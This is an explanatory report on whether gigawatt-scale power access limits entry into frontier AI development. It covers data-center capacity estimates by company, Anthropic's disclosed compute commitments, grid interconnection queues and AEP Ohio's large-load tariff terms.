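# Gigawatt Power Access as a Barrier to Entry in Frontier AI

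## Gigawatts, frontier AI and barriers to entry: the terms and the question

Companies train and run advanced AI models in data centers, groups of buildings full of specialized computer chips. The largest can now draw more than a gigawatt (GW) of electricity. A gigawatt is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), about what the city of Seattle uses on average. Few organizations can get that much electricity to one place, and fewer still can get it quickly. Access to power may therefore act as a barrier to entry, an obstacle that keeps newcomers out of a market or burdens them more than existing firms. The possible newcomers here are organizations that want to become frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day on computers they own or rent.

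### Measuring a gigawatt site

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. A 1 MW generator running at full capacity for an hour produces 1 megawatt-hour of energy, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, uses the same arithmetic in its Seattle comparison. The city uses roughly 9 million megawatt-hours a year, which averages about 1 GW over 8,760 hours.

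A site drawing 1 GW all year would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. American power plants generated about 4,429 billion in 2025, according to EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, so the site would use about 0.2% of the total. The country has enough energy for it, but delivering that energy where and when the site needs it is difficult. Grid operators must match supply to demand at every moment, and the site needs its gigawatt at one spot on the network from the day its chips are ready to run.

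A data center also uses more electricity than its computers do, because cooling, power conversion and lighting take a share. IT power is the capacity available to the computing hardware alone, and total facility power includes the rest. The ratio between them is the peak power-usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, ranks first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Epoch's default peak PUE for hyperscalers (the companies that run very large cloud data centers, chiefly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) is 1.2, which puts the whole facility at about 1,244 MW. That is roughly one and a half times the city of San Diego's average draw of 800 MW.

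This comparison is rough. San Diego's figure is an average of actual use, while New Carlisle's is a maximum that the data center may not reach. The 1.2 is an assumption that Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies to any hyperscaler site without better evidence; it uses 1.4 for other operators. The PUE figures that companies publish, such as Google's 1.09 for 2025, can't replace these values because they compare energy use averaged over a period, and cooling needs peak on hot days. The 1,037 MW is also an estimate. Epoch expects its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which for New Carlisle means between 740 and 1,450 MW.

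The choice between the two measures can change a comparison considerably. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 824 MW of IT power for OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, so New Carlisle looks about a quarter larger. But Epoch puts each of Abilene's eight buildings at 147 MW of facility power, or 1,176 MW in total, and by that measure New Carlisle is only 6% larger. The choice also changes the date a site reaches a gigawatt. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists 910 MW of IT power in March 2026 and 1,037 MW in October. If facility power is 1.2 times IT power, the campus passed 1 GW of facility power in March, seven months before it passed 1 GW of IT power.

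### Operating, contracted and announced capacity

Operating capacity is what a site can draw today. Contracted capacity is power or computing capacity under a signed agreement, whether or not anyone has built it. Announced capacity is what a company has said it intends to build. Press reports often give announced capacity, which is usually the largest of the three. New Carlisle had about 1,037 MW of IT power in operation in October 2026, and Epoch projects 1,925 MW in 2028. Weise and Metz's New York Times report, *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*, gave the complex's planned consumption as 2.2 GW.

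The gap between contracts and working sites can be wider still. CoreWeave (2026), a "neocloud" whose main business is renting out AI chips, reported over 1.7 GW of active power at the end of September 2026 and over 4.6 GW under contract, so a little more than a third of its contracted power was running. The rest cannot yet be used to train models. On CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), in May, management expected most of the 3.5 GW then under contract to be online by the end of 2027.

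Announcements are even weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* recounts that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene after construction had begun. The developer Crusoe cut its plans for another Texas site, Goodnight, from seven buildings to as few as three or four. A company that has announced 5 GW but has 500 MW in operation currently has only the 500 MW. Its announcements may still matter to competitors if they tie up land, equipment or grid capacity that others could have used.

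### Why training and serving both take so much

Training sets a model's internal parameters by running an enormous number of calculations over data. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, a model Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took around 500 trillion trillion operations, which would take a 2024 iPad Pro several hundred thousand years. Developers finish in a reasonable time by running very many chips at once, which uses a lot of electricity. A single cabinet of 72 Nvidia Blackwell processors draws over 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes.

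Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Grok 4's training used about 100,000 of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) projected that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million if the trend held. The power needed depends on the chips. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, has about 1.27 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, and Abilene, which uses Nvidia's, has about 0.81. The figures in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, for a site still under construction in July 2026, imply 0.39. At those three rates, 2.5 million H100-equivalents would need about 3.2 GW, 2 GW or just under 1 GW. A developer short of electricity can therefore make up part of the gap with more efficient chips.

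Serving means running the finished model for its users. One answer takes little computing compared with a training run, but each occupies chips for several seconds, and the load grows with the number of customers and continues as long as the model has users. Distance from those users hardly matters, because a signal crosses from Texas to New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a typical 1,000-word reply. A company can therefore serve customers from wherever it finds power. Training has been harder to spread across distant sites, because chips working on one model must exchange data constantly. The same buildings can be used for training and serving, so a developer with a fixed number of megawatts has to divide them between training its next model and serving its current customers.

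### Four roles at one site

Phrases like "OpenAI's data center" or "Anthropic's gigawatt" name only one company, but up to four parties can be involved. The power supplier generates or delivers the electricity, the data-center owner owns the buildings and perhaps the land, the chip owner buys the computers, and the developer uses them to train and serve models.

At Abilene these are different organizations. According to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an entry in a trade database, the campus belongs to Lancium, Crusoe built the eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, and AEP Texas is the utility. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, lists a large set of on-site gas generators as a source of electricity besides the Texas grid. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them but owns none of the real estate. New Carlisle is simpler because Amazon both built the data centers and owns the chips, which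 Anthropic uses.

Because these roles are separate, how access to power affects entry depends on which role a newcomer wants to fill. Whoever develops the site has to obtain the gigawatt grid connection. An AI developer that rents computing capacity does not, and Anthropic trains frontier models on chips that belong to Amazon. The difficulty of obtaining power still affects renters indirectly, through the price and availability of capacity. Outsiders can seldom see how large this effect is, because companies often keep secret who uses a given data center and how much of it they use.

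### What counts as a barrier

Economists have never agreed on what a barrier to entry is. Joe Bain, who began the systematic study of the subject in 1956, defined it as an advantage held by established sellers, measured by how far they could persistently raise prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. In 1968, George Stigler defined it as a cost that firms entering an industry must bear but firms already in it do not.

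Suppose a gigawatt site requires several billion dollars for substations, transmission lines and generating plant, and incumbents paid the same when they built theirs. On Stigler's definition, this expense is not a barrier, however large it is, because newcomers pay nothing that incumbents didn't. On Bain's, it is a barrier if it keeps out enough rivals for incumbents to hold their prices up. The expense is a barrier on both definitions only if newcomers pay more than incumbents did, for instance because the easy connections are gone or because a utility now demands deposits that it never asked of earlier customers. Even then, Stigler would count only the difference.

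Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, used a small model to illustrate the disagreement. An incumbent has paid an entry cost F_i, a newcomer must pay F_e, and neither can recover the money by leaving. Stigler would see a barrier only if F_e is larger than F_i, and Bain generally whenever F_e is above zero. But the number of firms that enter depends on F_e alone. With demand of Q = 1 − P and no running costs, N newcomers can all make a profit only if F_e is below 1/(N + 2)². An entry cost of 0.10 leaves room for one newcomer and a cost of 0.05 for two, whatever the incumbent paid. Schmalensee concluded that Stigler's definition doesn't help predict entry. It is still useful for identifying whether early entrants have an advantage that latecomers can never match on equal terms.

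American courts have disagreed about what counts as a barrier to entry. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, contrast a 1984 case against AT&T, in which the court treated the need for large capital outlays as an important barrier, with a 1986 case in which another court applied Stigler's definition and found no barriers in health insurance. McAfee, Mialon and Michael Williams had proposed a classification to clear up the confusion in *What is a barrier to entry?* (2004). Their "economic" barrier follows Stigler's definition. An "antitrust" barrier is a cost that delays entry and leaves society worse off than immediate entry at the same cost would. They also separated "primary" barriers, which deter entry on their own, from "ancillary" barriers, which only reinforce other barriers.

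Their treatment of sunk costs (money a firm cannot get back if it fails) fits gigawatt sites well. A large outlay alone need not stop entry, since most firms can raise the money if entry looks profitable. Uncertainty alone need not stop it either, since uncertainty fades. Together they give a firm good reason to wait, because it can no longer choose to stay out once it has built, and waiting may show whether the demand is real. The two ancillary barriers then combine into a primary one that delays entry.

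### Cost and delay

A cost barrier makes entry unprofitable for a newcomer, while a delay barrier only postpones it. Bain and Stigler both wrote about the long run, where delay does not matter. Carlton (2005) argued in *Barriers to Entry* that it is more useful to ask how fast entry will erode incumbents' profits. Competition authorities have had to decide how soon entry must happen to count as timely. In a note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005), the United States explained that its merger guidelines at the time generally set the limit at two years.

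Gigawatt data centers fall on both sides of that line. When Epoch launched its data hub in November 2025, the sites it tracked took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. New Carlisle reached 1 GW in March 2026, just over two years after land clearing began in February 2024. These figures exclude the time a company spends finding a site and securing power before work on the site begins.

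A two-year wait for electricity also does more harm in this industry than in a slower one, where it would mean some lost sales. Epoch estimates that the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, a newcomer that plans a site to match today's frontier and waits two years for electricity will open with about one twenty-fifth of the computing the frontier then requires.

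A company can sometimes spend money to shorten the wait for grid power. The plan at Abilene was to start on gas generators at the site and connect to the grid later, so that the chips would not sit idle while the connection was pending. This turns a delay barrier into a cost barrier for companies that can afford the generators, while others still face the delay.

### The two questions

Does scarce power reduce the number of frontier developers? Answering this requires separating power from the other things a newcomer lacks. Epoch's cost model puts a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks and $12 billion to buildings, land and utility works. An organization lacks capital if it has neither $38 billion nor a landlord willing to spend it, and it lacks chips if it has the money but cannot get the processors. Power is the binding constraint only for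 an organization that could obtain both but cannot get electricity in time. The same test applies to countries, whose power supplies differ greatly. Thirty gigawatts, the upper end of what Epoch expected American AI data centers to need by late 2027, is about 5% of power generation in the United States, 2.5% in China and 90% in the United Kingdom.

If access to power does limit the number of frontier developers, that could help or harm safety. Regulators would have fewer organizations to inspect and fewer parties to bring into an agreement. Gigawatt sites are also hard to hide because their cooling equipment usually shows up in satellite images, though the images don't show who is using the chips or for what. But a small group would control a technology of great economic and military value, with fewer rivals to check it.

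## How much power frontier developers and hyperscalers hold, 2024 to 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was the only frontier lab that had directly disclosed its power capacity over time. By its own account, it was operating about 0.2 GW when 2023 ended, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the close of 2025, so its capacity roughly tripled each year. Figures for the other labs come from rivals, financial filings, satellite images and chip sales, and they don't all measure the same thing.

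### Capacity by company

OpenAI rents nearly all of its computers, so its growth depends on the contracts it can sign. On April 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that this capacity consists of signed contracts. OpenAI had signed contracts for 3 GW of it in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW with Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

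Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program, had seven American sites with over 9 GW planned between them, but most of that capacity did not exist yet. Epoch AI estimated in April that Abilene, the most advanced site, was operating at 0.6 GW. In August, OpenAI leased an entire 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In November, it signed a six-year deal with TensorWave for 457 MW of capacity (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*).

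Anthropic also rents capacity, and the usual figure for how much it operates comes from OpenAI. In an April memo to investors, reported by Quartz (2026), OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 and forecast that it would have 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. OpenAI forecast 30 GW for itself by 2030. OpenAI wrote the memo to persuade investors that it was ahead, so it had a motive to understate Anthropic's capacity.

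Anthropic's contracts have since grown well past that forecast. The company had 15 GW under contract by October 2026, according to a figure from the news site The Information cited in *How AI is powered* (2026), Better Data Center Project's study of Anthropic's electricity use and emissions. The project could link only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of this to specific sites, leaving 5.4 to 9.1 GW with no identified location. Capacity without a site may still face the whole wait for power.

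xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose AI business goes by the name SpaceXAI. SpaceX reports "nameplate compute draw", the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each one draws. By that measure it had 0.4 GW in June 2025 and 1.4 GW in June 2026, according to Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, who cites the company's quarterly filing. SpaceX owns these chips but leases many of them out, including all of its Colossus 1 site to Anthropic.

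The chips Google and Meta own give a rough estimate of how much power they need. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 4 million were probably installed, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google's recent chips provide about 1,009 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so 4 million would need about 4 GW. Meta owned about 2.3 million, which would need about 2.4 GW at the 945 per megawatt that Epoch AI uses for a recent mix of Nvidia chips. The Meta estimate is too high if many of its chips were not yet installed, or too low if they are older than those in the mix.

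Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.2 GW. This figure excludes Amazon's Nvidia chips. In the table, Microsoft's operating figure covers a single site, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Company | Owns or rents | Operating | Contracted | Announced or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents | 0.6 GW, end of 2024; 1.9 GW, end of 2025 (stated by OpenAI) | Over 10 GW in the US, April 2026 (stated by OpenAI); 10 GW campus, August 2026 (Deutscher); 0.46 GW, November 2026 (Dina) | 30 GW by 2030 (OpenAI memo, in Quartz) |
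| Anthropic | Rents | 1.4 GW, end of 2025 (OpenAI memo, in Quartz) | 15 GW, October 2026 (Better Data Center Project) | 7–8 GW by end of 2027 (OpenAI's forecast, in Quartz) |
| xAI/SpaceX | Owns; leases much of it out | 0.4 GW, June 2025; 1.4 GW, June 2026 (SpaceX filing, in Heffernan) | — | 1.5 GW at Colossus 2, 2027 (Epoch AI) |
| Google | Mostly owns | About 4 GW, end of 2025 (converted from chip estimates by Epoch AI) | — | — |
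| Meta | Mostly owns | About 2.4 GW, end of 2025 (converted from chip estimates by Epoch AI) | — | 1.6 GW at Hyperion, 2028 (Epoch AI) |
| Microsoft | Owns; rents some | 0.64 GW at Fairwater Atlanta, late 2026 (Epoch AI) | — | 2.3 GW at Fairwater Wisconsin, 2028 (Epoch AI) |
| Amazon | Owns | 1.2 GW of Trainium2 chips, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | — | 1.9 GW at New Carlisle, 2028 (Epoch AI) |

Adding up a column would count some capacity twice. Colossus 1 is in both SpaceX's and Anthropic's operating totals because Anthropic began renting it from SpaceX in 2026. Amazon is due to build two of OpenAI's contracted gigawatts. In the last column, OpenAI's 30 GW is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's figures because it is a forecast for investors, whereas Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion.

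### The largest sites

In Epoch AI's ranking, as updated on November 6, 2026, New Carlisle was first at 1,037 MW of IT power, Colossus 2 in Memphis second at 946 MW and Abilene third at 824 MW. A later version of the data puts Colossus 2 first at 1,246 MW. Meta's Prometheus is fourth at 676 MW and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta fifth at 636 MW.

The sites rank differently by planned size. Fairwater Wisconsin is the largest at 2,263 MW, followed by New Carlisle at 1,925 MW, OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico at 1,750 MW, Meta's Hyperion at 1,632 MW and Colossus 2 at 1,531 MW. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach full size in 2027 and the other four in 2028.

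Epoch AI finds sites by searching company announcements, news reports, databases and social media. It then examines each site using satellite images, permits and company documents, and sometimes drone or thermal images. If it knows the type and number of chips, it multiplies that number by the server power per chip. Otherwise, it may infer the power from the cooling equipment visible at the site, a less reliable method.

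With the usual error band of a factor of 1.4, Colossus 2 has between about 890 and 1,740 MW and New Carlisle has between 740 and 1,450 MW, so either could be the larger site.

The ranking also leaves out much of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI covers 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power, and concentrates on those that opened in 2024 or later and will reach roughly 100 MW or more. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025. At 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, they would need about 17 GW, which is more than the 15.7 GW the 99 sites had almost a year later.

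A ranking by site especially understates Google's computing capacity, because Google spreads its chips widely. A mid-2026 table from Epoch AI lists 17 sites under Google's name, none of which was due to pass about 330,000 H100-equivalents before 2027. Colossus 2 has nearly 1.5 million, but Google owned more than three times that many in total at the end of 2025.

The capacity of the largest single site is still a useful measure of how fast the leaders are building. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth per year. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle had 300,000 in June 2025 and 690,000 in March 2026.

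Power use has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. The original 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 needed roughly 145 MW of IT power, or about 1,450 watts per chip. Colossus 2 has almost fifteen times the computing capacity and uses eight to nine times the power. A newcomer therefore needed about 145 MW to match the largest site in late 2024 and more than 1,200 MW two years later.

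### How much of the world's AI compute the leading developers use

Judging a company's position by its power requires knowing how much everyone else has. In a May 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated the share of the world's AI compute used by the five developers with the most: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta. The estimates cover research, training and serving, and count the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them. Epoch AI called them more tentative than its usual data.

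The first step was to turn gigawatts into chips. For each type of chip:

H100-equivalents = (power available ÷ power per chip) × (chip's peak performance ÷ H100's peak performance)

One megawatt of IT power runs about 690 H100s. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. These figures come from Epoch AI's September documentation.

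OpenAI has not published its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumed that the capacity OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier, to allow time for installation. It also allowed a 10% chance that OpenAI's gigawatts included cooling, which would mean fewer chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gave 1.64 million, so the power-based estimate looks sound. OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled in 2025 while its power tripled, because many of the new chips were more efficient.

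Anthropic's figure is less certain. Epoch AI started from the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo and assumed that about half of it powered Trainium2 chips, which provide only about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt. It estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The 1.4 GW is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Its spending is no evidence that OpenAI's memo understated Anthropic's capacity.

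It is hard to estimate how many of Google's and Meta's chips go to frontier AI because their other businesses use them too. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, and the rest serves its lab, Google DeepMind, and products such as recommendation systems. Meta split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommendations in mid-2025, according to outside estimates. Epoch AI's September update gave median estimates of 1.58 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI.

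The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold around 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were not yet running. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it took two quarters, only 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%. The 51% figure is somewhat too high, because a longer delay would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta. The conclusion in May that the five "probably" used less than half is reasonable, but it depends on an installation time that nobody has measured well.

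Epoch AI did not attempt a full breakdown of the rest. That capacity likely supports smaller language-model companies, firms that serve openly released models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations, among other uses. A newcomer could in principle rent some of it without waiting for a new grid connection, but would have to outbid the current users.

The opportunity may shrink. Epoch AI worked through an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples. Four divided by three is 1.33, so the two firms grow 33% faster than the world. After t years their share is:

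share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. If four or five leading developers split the capacity, the headroom would run out sooner.

The growth rates have some support. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and the world's capacity roughly tripled that year. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, two and a half to three times their 2025 power. But under the formula, the two firms' combined share of the world's capacity reaches 100% after about five and a half years, so the gap in growth rates has to close before then. Once it closes, the two firms can grow only as fast as the industry can build. Epoch AI calculated that to keep quadrupling capacity, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps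 $1 trillion in 2027. It considered this feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

### What Anthropic has told investors about its compute

Anthropic disclosed many of its contracts as it prepared to go public. It published its prospectus on October 26, 2026 with the total commitment redacted, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. It also gave no gigawatt figures or breakdown by chip type, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Journalists' own totals differ by almost $300 billion.

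The lower total, $518 billion, comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, in a report published as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The higher one, $782 to $807 billion, is the sum that Tom's Hardware calculated from the October prospectus. Setting the two side by side explains the difference (all figures in billions of dollars):

| Supplier | September report of the draft | October prospectus |
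|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | 161.2 | 161.2 |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| SpaceX | 84.5 | 120.5 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 |
| AMD | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Nscale | — | 44.6 |
| Lambda | — | 41.3 |
| More Google-designed chips, 2028–2031 | — | 125–150 |
| Total | 518.2 | 782–807 |

New or larger deals account for about $139 billion of the gap. The other $125 to $150 billion is Anthropic's estimate for chips it expects to receive later, and the payments depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver. Both totals mix minimum payments with maximums and estimates, so Anthropic is not certain to owe either amount.

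Anthropic disclosed compute commitments of $895.4 billion on November 2, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, and raised the total to $900.9 billion in an amendment on November 10. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with the rest extending to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

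This total is larger than the press estimates even though it excludes the later Google-designed chips. The seven biggest named deals come to about $644 billion, so roughly $250 billion appears to come from other agreements. According to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), about $213.8 billion of the November 2 total was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval.

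These dollar amounts are a poor substitute for the missing gigawatt figures. The Broadcom contracts lease equipment that still needs a building and electricity, while a cloud contract normally includes both. The terms also run from about three years for SpaceX to ten for Amazon, so a billion dollars buys different amounts of power for different lengths of time.

According to the prospectus, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at least two-thirds of that went to training, research and internal use. A newcomer with no customers to serve would still need most of that compute to keep up.

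A newcomer would also have to commit to capacity early. Anthropic has take-or-pay contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so it must pay for the agreed capacity even if it doesn't use it. Its total commitments are nearly seven times the $132 billion it held in cash and short-term investments. When demand exceeded its contracted supply, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute, which Infobae reports costs much more than capacity under long contracts. A newcomer that waits for proof of demand before signing would pay those higher prices for a larger share of its compute.

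## Grid connection queues and large-load tariffs

Much of Anthropic's contracted capacity has no identified site yet, and whoever builds it will need electricity. In the United States, developers usually get it by joining an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for a utility or grid operator to study and approve their connection. Many utilities also apply a large-load tariff, a set of special terms for very large customers that usually includes minimum payments, deposits and exit fees. These requirements delay newcomers and add to their expenses.

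### A 1 GW request from application to energization

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a guide from a utility that serves much of central Ohio, describes each step of requesting power. A company asking for 1 GW must own, lease or hold an option on the land. It gives AEP Ohio the location, the final load and a schedule for reaching that load. It also pays $100,000 for a load study, the same fee as for any other request of 100 MW or more.

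The study should take 45 to 60 days. Engineers add the new load to a computer model of the grid, then remove lines and transformers one at a time to see whether anything else overloads. They repeat the test with two failures in sequence. If equipment overloads or the voltage drops too far, the grid needs upgrades before the site can connect. Local upgrades link the site to the transmission network. Regional upgrades bring more power into the whole area and usually take longer.

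AEP Ohio then sends the customer two agreements. In the first, the customer promises to repay the full cost of the local work if it cancels the project or delays it by more than a year. The second sets the contract capacity, the minimum payments and an estimated start date. The customer loses its place in the queue if it doesn't sign within 60 days, and it has another 30 days to post collateral.

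A customer still has to wait for power after signing a contract. AEP Ohio reports the load to PJM, which operates the grid across 13 states, and PJM invites competing proposals for any regional lines needed. The contract begins only when the lines and substations are ready and AEP Ohio energizes the site. The customer may then take up to four more years to reach its full contract capacity.

### How long the wait is

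In November 2025, AEP Ohio (2025) told customers that it could not reliably serve any of 36 proposed data-center sites until a new high-voltage line from Indiana was completed, around the last quarter of 2031. The sites had together requested about 13 GW. About 8.7 GW could connect once the line was finished. The other 4.4 GW also needed a second regional project that PJM had not yet put out to bid, and AEP Ohio used 2033 as a planning date. A customer that applied by the September 2025 deadline therefore faces a wait of roughly six to eight years.

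AEP Ohio owns no power plants and studied only the wires, so even those dates depend on there being enough generating capacity, which looks doubtful. *Breaking the speed limit* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, counts 78 GW of committed data-center load in PJM against 36 GW of accredited generating capacity in the pipeline.

In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT is moving from studying projects individually to studying them in batches. According to LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, a tracker of the new rules, ERCOT would finalize the list of projects in the first batch on August 31, 2026 and allocate megawatts on April 9, 2027. Projects that miss the first batch wait for the next, for which modeling could start in June 2027. An allocation only gives a project permission to connect, and some projects will still need new power lines.

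Nieboer's *Scarcity Distortions* describes a study of 5,901 completed transmission upgrades in four markets. The slowest tenth took at least 54 to 62 months from authorization to service, not counting the applications and studies that came before. The gigawatt sites that Epoch AI tracks take less time to build, so a newcomer that needs a regional upgrade could finish its data center years before the grid can supply it.

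### Why the queues are so long

In a first-come queue, an early place is cheap to obtain and can be very valuable. A developer that doesn't know which utility will be fastest can file the same project with several and later withdraw all but one request. Speculators can claim a place without having a customer and hope to sell the land with its grid connection, and energy-first developers have made a business of doing this.

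By August 2026, developers had requested 1,066 GW of grid connections for US data centers, equal to about 83% of the country's utility-scale generating capacity. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* attributes the figure to a Wood Mackenzie analysis that Bloomberg first reported. Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to serving only about 28% of the requested capacity. About 12% already has firm commitments, and another 17% seems likely to get them (the sum differs because of rounding).

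Most of the queue is therefore not a forecast of demand, but 28% of 1,066 GW is still about 300 GW. Reuters' *Texas' halt on powering data centers reflects US reckoning over 'ghost' demand* puts 700 GW at more than ten times industry estimates of current US data-center use. This implies that 300 GW is more than four times current use, so removing every speculative request would still leave a serious shortage.

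Growth in requests also leads to more requests. As Nieboer argues, the harder power is to get, the earlier developers have to apply and the more places they try. Requests to connect to the Texas grid rose from about 48 GW in 2023 to more than 474 GW in 2026. A newcomer with a real project has to wait in the same queue as projects that won't be built, and grid planners have to guess which lines to build.

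### What large-load tariffs require

AEP Ohio had run out of regional transmission capacity into central Ohio and stopped signing new data-center customers there. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio adopted a settlement that ended the moratorium and set tariff terms for new data centers and expansions of 25 MW or more, as PUCO (2025) announced. Customers that already had service or a contract are exempt for now.

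The contract lasts for the ramp-up period of up to four years plus eight more. The customer pays for a minimum demand each month, whether or not it uses that much. If C is the contract capacity in megawatts, the minimum is:

for 25 to 75 MW: 15 + 0.85 × (C − 25)

above 75 MW: 57.5 + (C − 75), but never more than 0.85 × C

The minimum is also at least 85% of the customer's highest billing demand in the past 11 months, so a customer with a high recent peak may owe more. The figure was 65% under AEP Ohio's previous tariff, according to the law firm Vorys. The utility first asked for 90%, S&P Global reported.

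A customer can leave the tariff no earlier than five full years after the ramp-up, when exactly three years remain on the 12-year contract. The exit fee is 36 months of minimum charges, so even a customer that leaves early owes at least the minimum charges for all 12 years.

During a four-year ramp-up, the contract capacity must be at least 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of the final figure. For a 1 GW customer, the formula therefore sets that floor at 425, 552.5, 680 and 765 MW in those years, then at 850 MW for eight years, a total of 9,222.5 megawatt-years. A 50 MW customer would owe 386 megawatt-years, which is less per megawatt of capacity (7.7 megawatt-years, against 9.2 for the larger customer).

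The table assumes a demand charge of $10 per kilowatt per month, which is a round number for illustration and not AEP Ohio's actual rate. The charges, collateral and cash test would all halve at $5 and double at $20.

| AEP Ohio terms, four-year ramp-up | 50 MW customer | 1 GW customer |
|---|---|---|
| Study fee | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Minimum demand after ramp-up | 36.25 MW (72.5%) | 850 MW (85%) |
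| Minimum over 12 years | 386 MW-years | 9,222.5 MW-years |
| Minimum charges at $10 | $46 million | $1.1 billion |
| Collateral, unless exempt | $23 million | $553 million |
| Cash needed for exemption | Over $232 million | Over $5.5 billion |

The collateral requirement favors highly rated hyperscalers over unrated start-ups. The collateral equals half of the minimum charges for the full term. A customer is exempt only if it has credit ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's and holds cash of more than ten times the collateral. For one gigawatt, an unrated start-up must provide $553 million or a guarantee, while a hyperscaler that passes both tests posts nothing. Anthropic's cash reserves would probably satisfy the cash test, but the company would still need both ratings.

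A start-up can also avoid the collateral if a financial sponsor that meets the tests co-signs the contract. PUCO added this option in its order, according to Utility Dive. The option helps newcomers that have a wealthy backer, and that backer may well be a hyperscaler.

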